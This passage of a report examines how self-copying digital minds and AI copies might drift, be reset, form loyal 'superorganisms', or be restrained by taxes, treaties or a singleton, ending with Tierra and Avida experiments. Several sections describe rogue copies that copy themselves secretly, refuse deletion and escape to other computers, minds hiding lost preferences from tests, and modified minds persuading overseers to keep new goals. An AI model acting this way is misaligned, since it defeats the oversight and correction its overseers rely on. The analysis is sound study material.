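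A single lineage that accepted the redesigns would probably lose the preference, but if a thousand lineages accepted them and each kept or lost it independently, about 130 would keep it. The lineages that lost it would have grown just as much, so about 13% of the minds in the redesigned lineages would have the preference. That share could be higher only if the preference itself made lineages grow faster.

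A commenter on Hanson's blog post *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* suggested that very capable AI systems might refuse to make improved successors. If aligning a new AI with its maker's goals is hard, it would be hard for the first superhuman AI too, and that AI might not risk making a successor. Refusing could protect its goals if it had no serious rivals. But in the competition Shulman described, systems that took the risk would outgrow the cautious ones, unless their improvements failed often enough to cancel the benefit.

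### Resetting copies to a saved state

Shulman proposed preventing drift by deleting each copy before it has time to change. An operator tests a mind's loyalties, saves the mind, runs copies of that saved state for a limited period, and then replaces them with fresh ones. This requires copies that accept deletion. Shulman expected to find them in superorganisms, which are groups of related copies whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

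Restarting copies from the same saved state stops drift from accumulating. Suppose 1% of copies lose a preference during each month of experience. If every copy starts from that state and runs for a month, no more than about 1% of the running copies will lack the preference at any time, even after 100 months. But a copy that starts in month 100 won't know what its predecessors learned unless someone passes it on.

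The loss is small for short tasks. Shulman thought resets might even multiply productivity severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour, because every copy could start rested and at its best. The loss is much larger for work such as research, where each month's work builds on what was learned the month before. Shulman's answer was to save a new state after a mind had learned what a task required, then copy that state instead.

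A new saved state keeps any change in values along with the new knowledge. If a lineage saved a new state every month from a single copy, with a 1% monthly risk of losing the preference, the chance that it still had the preference after 100 months would be 37%. If the operator used tests to reject nine out of ten copies that had lost it, and saved a different copy instead, that chance would rise to about 90%. Shulman envisaged exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software. The tests would have to detect a lost preference even in a mind that had a reason to hide the loss.

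Copies could also leave notes for their replacements. These would preserve facts better than skills, and might also pass on some of the copies' values, since researchers have found that some language models pick up traits from training data written by other models. Whatever the method, a reset preserves the attitude to copying of whichever mind the operator saved, whether restraint or enthusiasm.

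### Safety pacts

Bostrom suggested "safety pacts" for minds that want to improve themselves. A mind gives agents it trusts the power to reverse a modification if they believe its earlier self would not have approved of how the modification changed it. An upload could appoint a copy of herself, made before the change, and give it a fixed period to undo the change.

A pact allows more learning than regular resets because it reverses only the changes that the overseer rejects. But the overseer might judge poorly. An unmodified copy may not understand a mind with new abilities, and the harm from a change might appear only after the period for reversing it has passed. The modified mind may also prefer its new goals and try to persuade the overseer to let it keep them.

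Lineages that wait to adopt improvements fall behind in a fast-growing economy. If a redesign adds 5% a month to a lineage's growth, a lineage that tests it for three months before adopting it will be about 14% smaller than an otherwise identical rival that adopted it at once. If it delays ten such redesigns by three months each, it will be less than a quarter of the rival's size. It could reduce the loss by testing each redesign on a few copies at high speed, but some effects might depend on interactions with other minds that are hard to speed up.

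The pact may also rule out a kind of learning that people value. Suppose an upload wants a million copies of herself, makes the first thousand, discovers that most of them are lonely, and decides to stop. Her preference might have drifted, or she might have learned something her earlier self would have wanted to know. A strict overseer would restore the desire for a million copies. A more tolerant one would have to decide which changes of mind were reasonable, and the more it allowed, the less stable her preferences would be.

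### Storing values for millions of years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that values could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They say artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed specifications of many different values perfectly, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for that long. Digital storage would hold the specifications, error correction would repair small faults, and copies in different places would protect against local disasters.

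A calculation shows how storage could last so long. Suppose ten sites each hold a complete record, each has an independent 1% chance of destruction every year, and lost sites are rebuilt from the surviving ones before the next year begins. The chance of losing all ten in a given year is one in a hundred billion billion. Over a trillion years, the total risk is about one in a hundred million. The calculation fails if the same event can reach every site, such as a global war or a campaign to hunt down every record.

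Preserving a record of a preference is easier than ensuring that minds keep acting on it. If a mind kept its goals in a separate file that learning never altered, error correction would be almost enough. But in human brains, and presumably in uploads, preferences are mixed up with memories and skills, so learning can change them. The institution would then need trustworthy minds to interpret the record, and those minds could also drift unless the institution reset them.

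An instruction to make as many copies of a certain upload as possible may be clear when she writes it, but if minds merge and split as Prisco expected, someone will have to interpret it by deciding which minds count as copies of her. The institution could still learn new science and better ways of making copies, but the more perfectly it preserved its values, the less able it would be to learn that they were mistaken.

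Finnveden and colleagues claim that it is feasible to preserve preferences this way, but not that anyone will choose to do so. A love of copying would have no special advantage, since the same technology could preserve a rule against uncontrolled copying. Their argument makes it less plausible that drift will inevitably erase a favoured preference, at least if a powerful institution wants to keep it.

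### Hanson's view of cultural drift

Hanson expected digital minds to face much stronger selection than humans do today, but he saw no reason for cultural drift to slow on its own. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he argued that human cultures have become less varied and change faster from within, while selection among them has weakened. He thought their norms might be drifting away from what helps a culture survive, and saw falling birth rates as one consequence.

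Digital minds would change this mainly through competition. Once unregulated copying had driven wages to subsistence, as in his earlier scenarios, badly adapted cultures could succumb to poverty, disease and war. Another commenter asked whether a virtual world could easily prevent these, especially disease. Poverty would be the hardest to prevent, since somebody must still pay for the hardware that software runs on.

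Hanson assumed that digital minds would inherit roughly the human mix of reluctance to change and admiration for people who campaign for change. Their world would be faster, but they would drift about as much as humans do relative to its speed. In terms of the earlier formula, he expected a larger w and about the same m. If 4% of copiers' descendants lose the preference each generation, raising w from 1.05 to 1.2 increases the copiers' final share from 16% to 76%.

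But the formula may not apply to every preference. Hanson distinguishes traits that vary among people who live together from norms that a whole culture shares. Selection can act on individual traits within a single culture, but it can improve shared norms only if there are several cultures and some do better than others. If all digital minds shared one culture and one view of how much copying was decent, stronger competition between individuals might do little to change that view. Hanson was unsure how much cultural variety there would be. Easy communication would bring digital minds together, but different groups might manage the transition from biological humans differently.

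He also thought that humans might prolong drift by controlling digital minds so strictly that they couldn't form cultures of their own. *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* argued that rapid growth in the number of digital minds, in a competitive capitalist economy, could plausibly provide enough selection to correct cultural drift. He considered this the most likely remedy, though he didn't expect the technology to arrive in time. His prediction about drift is weaker than his prediction about selection, because it assumes that digital minds will resemble humans and make little use of resets or goal protection. An AI system designed to keep its goals could behave quite differently.

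### When conditions change

A lineage that stops all drift may still lose if its environment changes. Nilsson and Snoad studied a model in which the fittest sequence changes by one letter every few generations. As usual, the population fails to keep up if copying is too inaccurate. It also fails if copying is too accurate, because with so few variants, hardly any members have the newly favoured sequence when the change comes.

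In one example, the sequence has 50 letters, a different version becomes the fittest every second generation, and the fittest version reproduces five times as fast as the others. The population keeps up only if each letter is copied with an accuracy between 98.8% and 99.97%. The upper limit is usually much closer to 100%. When conditions change more slowly or selection is stronger, an error rate as low as 1 in 10²² can be enough for the population to keep up. That calculation assumes an infinite population, and a real one might contain no suitable variant.

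*The Effect of Mutators on Adaptability in Time-Varying Fitness Landscapes* (2008) adds strains with unusually high mutation rates, known as mutators. In some changing environments, ordinary strains can't adapt fast enough and only mutators survive. If the environment changes faster still, any mutation rate high enough to keep up would also destroy what the population has already gained.

Digital minds could adapt without random errors, by deliberately trying different behaviour and keeping what worked. Whether a frozen copying preference would stay fit depends on how much of the rest of the mind is also frozen.

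A fixed habit of copying at every opportunity is risky. Suppose a lineage with this habit leaves 1.05 descendants for every one left by an ordinary lineage in good times, but only 0.9 in bad times, when many copies can't pay for their hardware. If good and bad generations are equally common, the lineage's size relative to ordinary lineages halves about every 25 generations. Good times would have to make up more than about 68% of generations for the lineage to gain on ordinary ones.

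A mind with a fixed desire for copies, but free to choose how to pursue it, could do much better. It could stop copying in bad times, save, and start again when wages recovered. If making these decisions reduced its growth by 1%, and it otherwise matched ordinary minds in bad times and kept its advantage in good ones, it would outgrow them by about 1.4% a generation. Christiano's argument about patience applies to such a mind, because its ultimate goal hardly affects how it competes.

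Flexibility doesn't help enough if the mind insists on exact copies of its current self. Suppose it earns four times what it costs to run, and improved rivals drive down the price of its work by 5% a year. After about 27 years, its copies will earn only enough to cover their running costs, after which it will have to support them from savings. It could keep learning new skills, but then its later copies would no longer match the mind it wanted to preserve.

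A preference that disappears from every running mind might still return. If someone keeps a saved copy of a mind that was eager to copy itself, and conditions later reward fast copying again, an investor could run that copy and restart the lineage.

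## Whether copy groups or governments can hold copying back

Copies of one mind might restrain each other even where no law requires it. An upload who shares her aims with a thousand copies of herself might let one of them take over her computer, or agree to stop copying if that would make the whole group richer. Biologists use an inequality to work out when selection favours such sacrifices.

### Hamilton's rule and exact copies

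The biologist William D. Hamilton published the rule in 1964. As *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* states it, selection favours a social behaviour if

rb − c > 0

where c is the fitness that the behaviour costs the individual, b is the fitness that others gain from it, and r is the genetic relatedness between them. Human siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a gene for dying to save one's siblings spreads only if each death saves more than two of them.

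*The Meaning of Death*, on cell suicide in single-celled parasites, explains that relatedness, r, measures how similar two individuals are compared with the average. When all the parasites in an infection belong to a single clone, r equals 1, and selection favours self-sacrifice whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Fresh copies of a digital mind are in the same position because, at the moment of copying, the copy that benefits shares the preference behind the sacrifice.

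Value drift lowers r, as it does in Rogers's model of saving. Suppose one copy gives its hardware to another that will use it 5% better. Selection favours the gift between fresh copies, but opposes it if one in ten recipients has lost the willingness to make such gifts, because 0.9 × 1.05 is less than 1. If the recipient would use the hardware three times as well, selection would favour the gift until two thirds of recipients had lost that willingness.

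Hamilton's rule, though developed for genes, may also apply to software. According to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, its most general form covers all natural selection, including "greenbeard" traits, which lead their bearers to help anyone with the same trait, whether or not they are kin. Unrelated minds that could inspect each other might form groups based on such a trait. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* tested the original rule with evolving robots. The rule's predictions were always correct, even though selection was strong and the robots' genes interacted in ways that theorists usually assume do not occur.

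Hamilton's rule predicts which behaviour will spread, but a particular mind may not want to behave that way. If every copy of an upload refuses to die for the others, her lineage has no variation in this trait for selection to act on. Selection can then only favour other lineages whose founders felt differently.

### What a lineage gains from willing deletion

Shulman argued that such differences between lineages would lead to superorganisms, because a group can do far more work if its members accept deletion. Some of the extra output comes from restarting workers from a state saved when they were rested, but a larger source could be experiments in training. A superorganism could teach a thousand copies of a mind in a thousand different ways, test them, keep the best and delete the rest to free hardware for the next round.

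Suppose the copies' productivity varies with a standard deviation of 2%. The best of a thousand would then be about 6.5% above average, and ten rounds of selection would nearly double productivity if the tests were accurate and the gains lasted. Shulman also imagined changing the software to imitate drugs or brain surgery. He expected most of these changes to leave copies impaired or mentally ill, so the group would have to delete many failures for each success. Some discoveries would work only on the mind that took part in the experiments, which would give its lineage a growing advantage that others couldn't copy.

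Shulman thought some people already had views about death that would let them accept deletion. He cited a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer took the opposite view. He noted that the question covers only a person's later self, so the answers are weaker evidence about attitudes to deleting one of two copies that exist side by side. Other people might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier might die for her country.

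Even an upload who cared only about her own future selves would have a reason to found a loyal group. Suppose she makes two copies and cares equally about both. She will get more of what she wants if they also care equally about each other, so she would want to train them to do so.

When wages are at subsistence level, a small advantage is enough for a superorganism to outbid ordinary emulations for hardware. Suppose hardware for one emulation rents for $1 a day, which is all an ordinary emulation can earn. If members of a superorganism each earn $1.10, the group can offer $1.05 for the hardware and still make a profit. Ordinary emulations who depend on wages can then no longer pay the rent. Shulman concluded that superorganisms could easily dominate an unregulated market and make up most of the population.

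Selection would then favour loyalty to the group. Someone who wanted as many copies as possible of her present self would be a poor recruit, because she would object when the group replaced those copies with better workers.

### Why a superorganism might stop copying

A superorganism may also make more money by copying less. Suppose a superorganism has trained an exceptional lawyer, and each copy costs $10 a day to run. The daily wage per copy starts at $100 and falls by $1 for every 1,000 copies at work. With 90,000 copies, the wage is $10 and the superorganism makes no profit. With 45,000, the wage is $55 and it makes about $2 million a day, its maximum profit.

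A superorganism with stable, shared values could limit copying by choosing not to make more copies. Shulman pointed out that anyone else would need patents or copyright to enforce such a limit, and that the incentive for piracy would be unprecedented because labour is such a large part of business costs. Hanson had suggested in 1994 that some families of uploads would centralise decisions about copying so that they could recover the cost of training.

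A group can show this restraint without wanting fewer copies overall. It might spend the profit on copying a different worker, and its total numbers might then grow faster. But the restraint only works if the group has the trade to itself. If a rival trains equally good lawyers, their copies can take the work that the first group leaves undone.

### A member that copies for itself

In this example, a member who secretly runs one extra lawyer earns about $45 a day from it. The extra lawyer also lowers everyone's wage by a tenth of a cent, which costs the group's 45,000 copies about $45 in total. A loyal member would therefore see no point in doing this, but a member who cared only about her own income would see a gain of almost $45. If enough members did the same, the profit would disappear.

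If her copies shared her disloyalty and doubled every 10 days, they would number 45,000 in about five months. A superorganism that resets its members every month could stop this early, but only on hardware it controls. If she had rented computers elsewhere, it would have to find and delete about 7% of her hidden copies every day just to keep their number from growing.

Cancer shows that starting out nearly identical does not guarantee cooperation. The cells of a body descend from one fertilised egg, and most give up their own reproduction to help pass on the genes they share. *Cancer*, a paper on the ecology of tumours, describes cheaters as individuals that benefit from a group while withholding some or all of their contribution. Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, noted that cancer cells cheat on five foundations of cooperation: limits on cell division,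 controlled cell death, division of labour, allocation of resources and upkeep of the surroundings. A rogue copy of a digital mind could likewise copy itself without permission, refuse deletion, neglect its job, take hardware and damage shared systems.

*Principles of cooperation across systems* raises the possibility that cells in advanced cancers start to cooperate again, this time for the good of the tumour. Some might limit their own division to help the cell they came from. A rogue lineage might also become a disciplined superorganism, since loyalty among its members would bring the same advantages as in the group it left.

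Unlike a body, a superorganism can defend itself against rogue copies by comparing its members with a saved original. But ordinary learning also makes a copy differ from the original, so the group would have to tell learning apart from changes that make a copy go rogue. A tumour usually dies with the body it grew in, but a rogue copy with money and a network connection could move to another computer and outlive its superorganism.

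### Hanson's reply to Shulman

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson agreed that shared values help minds coordinate, but he doubted that they help very much or that groups can maintain them easily. He observed that successful species and organisations often enforce strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones, as when a firm's members share more values than a nation's.

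Hanson thought Shulman imagined a mind's values as a small file that every part of a large system could use with few extra resources. Hanson doubted that values separate so neatly from the rest of a mind. When copies adapt to different jobs, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

Using only brief copies of one central mind would avoid this problem but slow innovation. If one copy spends a year on tax law and another on shipping contracts, there may be no way to merge what they have learned. The copy with the best average performance might be much worse at each job than a specialist. Shulman suggests saving a new state once a mind has learned a task. This would preserve the specialists, but the group would then have to check the loyalties of many saved minds.

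Hanson also thought that property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the same gains. An emulation could agree before copying that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to live. Selection would favour minds who accepted such terms peacefully, but he expected this acceptance to require much less selection than devotion to a superorganism would. Lineages would need property rights anyway to protect them from each other, so applying the same rights within a lineage would take little extra effort.

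A contract could also forbid a copy to make further copies. But someone would have to enforce it if the copy changed its mind and moved abroad, and Shulman's superorganisms are designed to work without courts. A commenter on the post also noticed a gap in Shulman's approach. If every copy believed that the individual came first, the copies would all have the same values and still not sacrifice themselves.

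Hanson's argument about scale seems stronger than his argument about contracts. He expected many workers to be copies of the same highly trained emulation, and thought these copies would agree on values more easily, but saw no reason to expect much more coordination on a larger scale. If he was right, the population would contain many fairly loyal groups competing with each other. Each group might restrain its own members, but selection would still favour the groups that grew fastest.

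### Bostrom's two remedies

Bostrom asked how a whole society could protect eudaemonic agents from competitors who gave up everything that didn't increase their fitness. He saw only two solutions. Society could prevent such competitors from arising, or it could change the conditions of competition so that eudaemonic agents were fitter.

He called prevention a "non-starter" because he saw no practical and ethical way to remove people who already had the relevant preferences. Preventing new cases might require a static society that banned experiments, enhancement and social reorganisation, which he thought undesirable in itself. He thought prevention had a limited use where the harm was clear and preventing it would require little sacrifice, as with a law against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

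Changing the conditions has precedent, because laws and customs already affect who has descendants. Bostrom's example was uploads outsourcing their own thinking. A ban would prevent a lot of useful work, whereas a tax on outsourcing, combined with subsidies for eudaemonic minds, would allow it where it was most valuable. Society could also tolerate non-eudaemonic agents that did no harm. If they took half of all resources but made the total four times as large, eudaemonic agents would have twice as much as before.

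A similar tax could apply to copying. In the report's first worked example, fast copiers double every 10 days and everyone else every 20. If every lineage grows by reinvesting its income, a 50% tax on the fast copiers' income would equalise the growth rates, and a higher tax would give everyone else the advantage. With a subsidy for slow copiers, a 25% tax would be enough, but it would pay for the subsidy only if the two groups had equal wealth. When fast copiers are one in a million, taxing them can't fund much of a subsidy for the rest.

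A tax on each copy would also affect minds differently depending on why they make copies. A mind that makes copies for profit stops when the tax exceeds the profit, while one that loves copying for its own sake may carry on at a loss, making its lineage poorer. The tax would therefore select against a love of copying without anyone having to identify which minds have it.

Bostrom considered whether a free market would make such policies unnecessary, since people who value a eudaemonic way of life can spend their own money on it. He doubted this would be enough, partly because property rights may fail or not cover unclaimed resources, and partly because the eudaemonic agents' values might drift.

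His remaining doubt was about free riders. Suppose a million people would each pay $100 to ensure that eudaemonic minds survive into the distant future, and a fund could achieve this for $50 million. Together they value the result at twice its cost. But if one person's $50 raises the chance of success by one in a million, that person gets only a hundredth of a cent's worth of benefit from it. Each person may therefore decide to let the others pay, which would leave the fund with no money.

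### Why selection returns between rival powers

Suppose one country taxes fast copying heavily enough to stop it from spreading. Bostrom argued that selection would then reappear between countries. Unless the policy happened to maximise productivity, the country would fall behind powers that pursued only growth. It would eventually become marginal, disappear or abandon the policy, which it might do early if it expected to lose.

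When growth is fast, a small difference in growth rates can soon leave a restrained country far behind. If the unrestrained country's economy doubles every 30 days and the restrained country's every 33, the first will be ten times as large as the second in three years.

Shulman also imagined a military danger, in which a surprise attack would destroy the other side completely but provoke a response that killed 90% of the attacker's population. Self-concerned individuals would consider this a disaster, but for a superorganism it might be no worse than everyday deletion, since it could build new hardware with the spoils of war and replace the dead copies. At one doubling every 30 days, replacing them would take about 100 days.

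Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no outside competitors. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) wrote that a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control major features of its territory, including taxation. It could be a world democracy, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a self-enforcing moral code. It need not interfere much with daily life.

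### Whether something less would do

Shulman described how superorganisms might enforce a treaty. Each side would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which would run inside open-source software and share the same sensory feeds. Any member could report a violation to the outside world, but only in short public messages that left little room for secret codes. The teams would regularly return to saved states, so that no member could take home what it had learned about the other side's defences.

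Shulman expected that a large enough system of this kind would produce a singleton. But rival powers might instead agree to a treaty that would limit only copying and leave each power free to set taxes and control territory. Such a treaty wouldn't create a singleton by Bostrom's definition, yet it could stop countries from gaining an advantage by copying faster. They could still compete in other ways, such as cutting leisure, so the treaty wouldn't protect everything Bostrom wanted to save.

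A shared moral code might achieve as much with no central authority. In Bostrom's version, followers of the code favour other followers, so once enough agents join, self-interest leads the rest to join too. The threshold could be high. Suppose copying without limit adds 5 percentage points to a mind's monthly growth, and trade adds up to 8 points to any mind's growth, in proportion to the share of the population willing to trade with it. If followers and violators trade only with their own kind, followers do better only when they make up more than 81% of the population. A violator who can hide its copying gets the extra growth from copying and also the benefit of trading with followers.

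Secure property rights would help most if everything valuable were already owned. If restrained minds owned 60% of all hardware and never sold or rented it to fast copiers, fast copiers could never run on more than 40% of it. The owners and their successors would have to keep refusing good offers, which would lose them some income. They would also need protection from powers that might seize the hardware, and this raises the original problem again unless defence takes few resources.

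A large lead gives a country time. If the restrained country in the example above started 1,000 times as large as its rival, the rival would need about nine years to catch up. The leader could use those years to negotiate, or to prevent others from developing the technology to challenge it. Bostrom saw such prevention as one way a singleton might form.

His claim that only a singleton would work is therefore too strong if the aim is only to limit copying, although a treaty on copying would still have to cover every power able to run large numbers of minds. The claim is more plausible for the broader aim of protecting all eudaemonic activities. It is also harder to disprove because his definition of a singleton includes moral codes and stable alliances as well as governments.

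### What a singleton risks

A bad singleton would affect an entire civilisation. Bostrom noted that rivals can overtake or invade a badly run state, and that its people can leave or learn from better societies abroad. A singleton has no such outside checks. Preserving varied societies within it might help, but a bad singleton would have little reason to preserve them. Bostrom also warned that a singleton could add bureaucracy and that someone might try to create one by force.

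Superorganisms would make both good and bad governments easier to run. Shulman imagined a police force with one loyal copy for every other resident, all started from the same saved state. It could enforce limits on copying and protect a liberal constitution. It could also maintain a permanent totalitarian regime, because a dictator whose police never changed their minds would be very hard to remove.

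The singleton would also have to control its members as they spread out. Bostrom suggested giving space colonists a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on. Safety standards for reproduction would rise as technology improved. If the chance of a defection were 1% in every generation, the chance of at least one over 100 generations would be 63%. If it started at 1% and halved each generation, the total risk would stay below 2% however long the process lasted.

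Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life would eventually form a singleton. But he treated what to do now as a separate question, because creating a singleton could make oppression global and permanent.

### Limits that humans might accept for themselves

Equal welfare payments and equal votes would give fast copiers an additional advantage. Shulman and Bostrom repeated Bostrom's earlier warning that fast copiers could exhaust a guaranteed income. Suppose a government divides $1 billion a year equally among a million minds, so that each gets $1,000. If the number of minds doubles every 20 days, there will be about a billion after 200 days, and each will get $1 a year, which might be enough for a digital mind to live on but not for a human.

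Shulman and Bostrom asked what people would do if they could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They expected societies to restrict reproduction, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond that would cover the child's needs, or by issuing a limited number of permits. If humans would accept such rules for themselves, similar rules for digital minds may be fair.

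A bond would make it harder to start a copy in debt, as Hanson's contract lawyer does, unless a lender also paid for the bond. It would favour lineages that could save or borrow. A permit system would need a fixed total number of permits or a limit for each lineage. If every new mind received its own permit, copying would create more permits and the system would not limit it.

For elections, they suggested that someone who makes copies might have to share one vote with those copies. An upload with 999 copies would then have no more political power than before, and fast copiers couldn't repeal the limits on copying by outnumbering everyone else. In his debate with Hanson, Hughes suggested a legislature with one chamber representing personalities and another representing bodies. Prolific copiers could win control of the chamber for bodies but not the one for personalities.

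Shulman and Bostrom favoured a compromise between humans and "super-beneficiaries", minds that get much more well-being than humans from the same resources. Giving humans 0.01% of resources would be about 99.99% as good for total welfare as giving super-beneficiaries everything. It might also be more than 90% as good for humans as having everything themselves, because digital minds would make the world so rich. The bargain would be hard to keep when humans were vastly outnumbered.

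They suggested creating a large majority of happy digital minds who wanted to uphold the agreement and would design later generations to do the same. This would make restraint a heritable preference. That restraint would last only if the majority's preferences didn't drift and it could stop any faster-growing minority, so the approach would work best alongside limits on copying.

The proposal raises an ethical problem, because many people would object to engineering children's preferences so that they consent to an arrangement. Shulman and Bostrom replied that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, and may have no natural default to use. A mind designed with a mild respect for human interests might also avoid the inner conflict that such engineering could cause in a person. This reply is less convincing for uploads, because a copied human brain already has default preferences.

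### Hanson's case for allowing copying

Hanson thought governments should allow uploading and copying, or tax them if voters demanded action. He expected wages to fall but total wealth to rise. If most humans owned shares in firms that lent money to uploads, their investment income could more than make up for their lost wages. The uploads who copied themselves most would each be poorer, but they would have chosen many poor copies over one rich one, much as parents accept the expense of children.

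He objected that a ban would drive copying abroad or into hiding, an argument he later repeated to Hughes. Computers would become cheaper during the delay, so the first uploads could run faster and make more copies. Copies of a few dozen people could fill almost every kind of job before anyone else had a chance, and the sudden change could cause military and social instability.

He also thought that uploads who lived, worked and traded with everyone else would be less likely to revolt, so he advised against taxing uploads especially heavily or treating them as property. He admitted that the revenue from a tax might not reach the people it was meant to help, because governments often fail to identify who has lost out. The tax would also take from copies who were poor, measured per mind, to pay relatively rich humans. Brin thought a tax on rapid reproduction could also encourage minds to invest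 more in fewer offspring.

Hanson told people who didn't want many copies to get used to leaving a "rich but marginalized lineage". His advice does not aim to stop selection. Addressing Bostrom's concerns would require a much heavier tax than one meant to compensate displaced workers. In the first worked example, if fast copiers' income were taxed at 10%, they would reach half the population after about 500 days instead of 400.

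## Experiments with self-copying computer programs

Researchers have been letting simple programs copy themselves and compete since about 1990, but no one has seen uploads, which are far more complex, do the same. Most of these programs are no more than a few hundred instructions long. They have no preferences, and the closest thing they inherit to a preference for copying is the code that copies them. Experiments on them can show what selection does to heritable differences in copying, but not how a mind that could plan ahead would respond to selection.

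### Faster copiers in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, described Tierra, a virtual computer in which programs competed for processor time and memory. He used a virtual machine partly because self-copying code that evolved on real computers might become a virus that was hard to eradicate.

He wrote one ancestor by hand, a program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. It located its own beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved a block of memory of that size and copied itself into it one instruction at a time. The first copy took 839 steps and each later one took 813. Once about 375 programs had filled 80% of the memory, a routine called the "reaper" began deleting them. It generally deleted the oldest first, but it deleted programs that kept making errors sooner.

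Each copy inherited its parent's instructions, with occasional mistakes. The system flipped a random bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and another for about every 10,000 instructions executed.

The way Ray divided processor time among programs determined whether selection favoured short or long ones. When every program received the same amount, short programs had an advantage because they needed less time to copy themselves. When the amount was proportional to a program's length, size made no difference. When it rose more than proportionally, selection favoured long programs, and in one such run they grew to more than 23,000 instructions.

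In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray measured how much faster copying became when short programs had the advantage. The shortest program that evolved had 22 instructions and copied itself in 146 steps, while its ancestor needed 5.75 times as many. Most of the gain came from the shorter length, but the program also used fewer steps per instruction copied, about 6.6 instead of 10.5. Programs about this short evolved in as few as 300 million executed instructions, or about five hours on the larger computers he used.

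Selection did not always find the fastest copier. Some runs stopped improving at 27 or 30 instructions, although they differed from the others only in their random numbers. Copying improved fastest when mutations affected about one program in four each generation. When mutations affected half the programs or all of them, the community often died out, as expected from the error threshold.

A slightly shorter program did not always displace a longer one either. Ray switched off mutation and ran a program of 79 instructions against slightly longer ones. It and a program of 80 both survived, and their numbers settled into a repeating cycle. A program of 93 died out after about 6 million executed instructions. A program of 89, which needed about 40% more steps than normal to copy itself, died out in less than a million. Under the replicator equation with constant growth rates, a program with even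 the slightest advantage would eventually win. The cycles suggest that growth in Tierra also depended on how many programs of each type there were.

One long run produced a more elaborate improvement. On each pass through a loop, the ancestor copied one instruction, checked whether it had finished, and jumped back to the start. A descendant of 36 instructions copied three on each pass, which saved most of the checking and jumping. It had also evolved a way to double its share of processor time. Selection for fast copying can therefore favour taking more resources as well as using them efficiently.

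The computer scientist Williams argued that programs which reproduce by copying themselves had evolved only "degenerate" ways of doing so. Using programs that reproduced by compiling their own source code, he demonstrated a more complex and more efficient replicator evolving from a simpler one. The three-instruction loop counts somewhat against his description, but most of Tierra's gains did come from discarding code.

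### Parasites and the programs that resisted them

Some of the most successful programs in Tierra could not copy themselves. A single flipped bit in the ancestor could change the marker in front of its copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant then calculated its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so its offspring lacked the copying routine.

Such a program would die out if it were alone. But Tierra let programs read and run one another's code, though not overwrite it, so the 45-instruction program could use a neighbour's copying routine. It copied faster than its host because it was shorter. Parasites like this typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

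The parasites didn't wipe out their hosts. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach, so they made errors and the reaper deleted them. The hosts then recovered, and the two populations rose and fell in cycles.

Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites, but later a parasite of 51 instructions overcame their resistance. Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaced the location and length stored in the parasite's processor with those of the hyper-parasite. From then on, the parasite's processor copied the hyper-parasite instead, and the ordinary parasites died out.

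This left a population of close relatives, in which programs of 61 instructions evolved that could reproduce only next to similar programs. Each relied on code at the end of its neighbour to return to its own starting point. Selection seems to have favoured cooperation because it let the programs be 24% shorter than the ancestor. Eventually, cheaters of 27 instructions appeared between the cooperating programs and took control of the processor as it passed from one to the next. The whole sequence took about a billion executed instructions.

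A digital mind that persuaded others to copy it, or ran its copies on their accounts, might likewise start a huge lineage even if it had little desire for copies. The cheaters resemble the rogue copies that could exploit a superorganism.

Parasites can prevent a few fast copiers from taking over. When Ray started a community with hosts of 20 different sizes, only the eight smallest sizes remained after 30 million instructions. When he added one type of parasite, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite. An economy of digital minds might likewise support more lineages if the most common ones attracted the most thieves, though the thieves would also do harm.

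The programs could not foresee any of this. Resistance arose only through chance mutations, and so did each way around it. Digital minds that noticed an intruder using their copying software could change the password the same day, and the intruder could plan for that. The conflict might therefore go through many more rounds in the same number of generations.

### Copying speed with and without other rewards

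Experiments with RNA in the 1960s had already shown molecules becoming shorter when selection acted on copying alone. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put viral RNA in a test tube with the enzyme and raw materials needed to copy it. The RNA no longer had to infect a cell, so any part used only for infection was a burden. Ofria, Adami and Collier report in *Selective Pressures on Genomes in Molecular Evolution* that the molecules became about seven times shorter as they evolved.

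Ofria and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Avida, a later system for evolving self-copying programs. They took programs that had evolved in a complex environment, where programs received extra processor time for performing useful calculations, and moved them to a simple one where every program received the same amount. The programs lost the code for the calculations, which no longer brought them extra time, and copied themselves faster.

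The results changed when the environment rewarded calculations. In other trials, each population began with a 20-instruction ancestor and could grow to 3,600 programs. One environment rewarded no calculations, another rewarded 10 logical operations, and a third rewarded 78. The researchers also gave longer programs more processor time, so being short was not an advantage in itself. Programs became longest in the environment with the most rewards. They needed more steps to make each copy, but the extra processor time more than made up for this, and they multiplied faster overall.

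Hanson's long-term investors succeed in much the same way, by spending on skills before making copies. The simple environment is closer to an economy in which a government pays every digital mind the same income whether it works or not. Skills would bring no extra copies in such an economy, and selection might favour minds without them.

Avida probably exaggerates how strong this pressure would be. Its programs spend most of their time copying code, so every unnecessary instruction delays reproduction. Ofria and colleagues expected the pressure to be weak where copying each symbol takes little time. A digital mind would probably use far more computing power in a year of work than in copying itself, so removing unused memories would hardly affect its growth. Removing an activity that took up half its day could affect growth a great deal, and Bostrom's fears about leisure concern this kind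 of removal.

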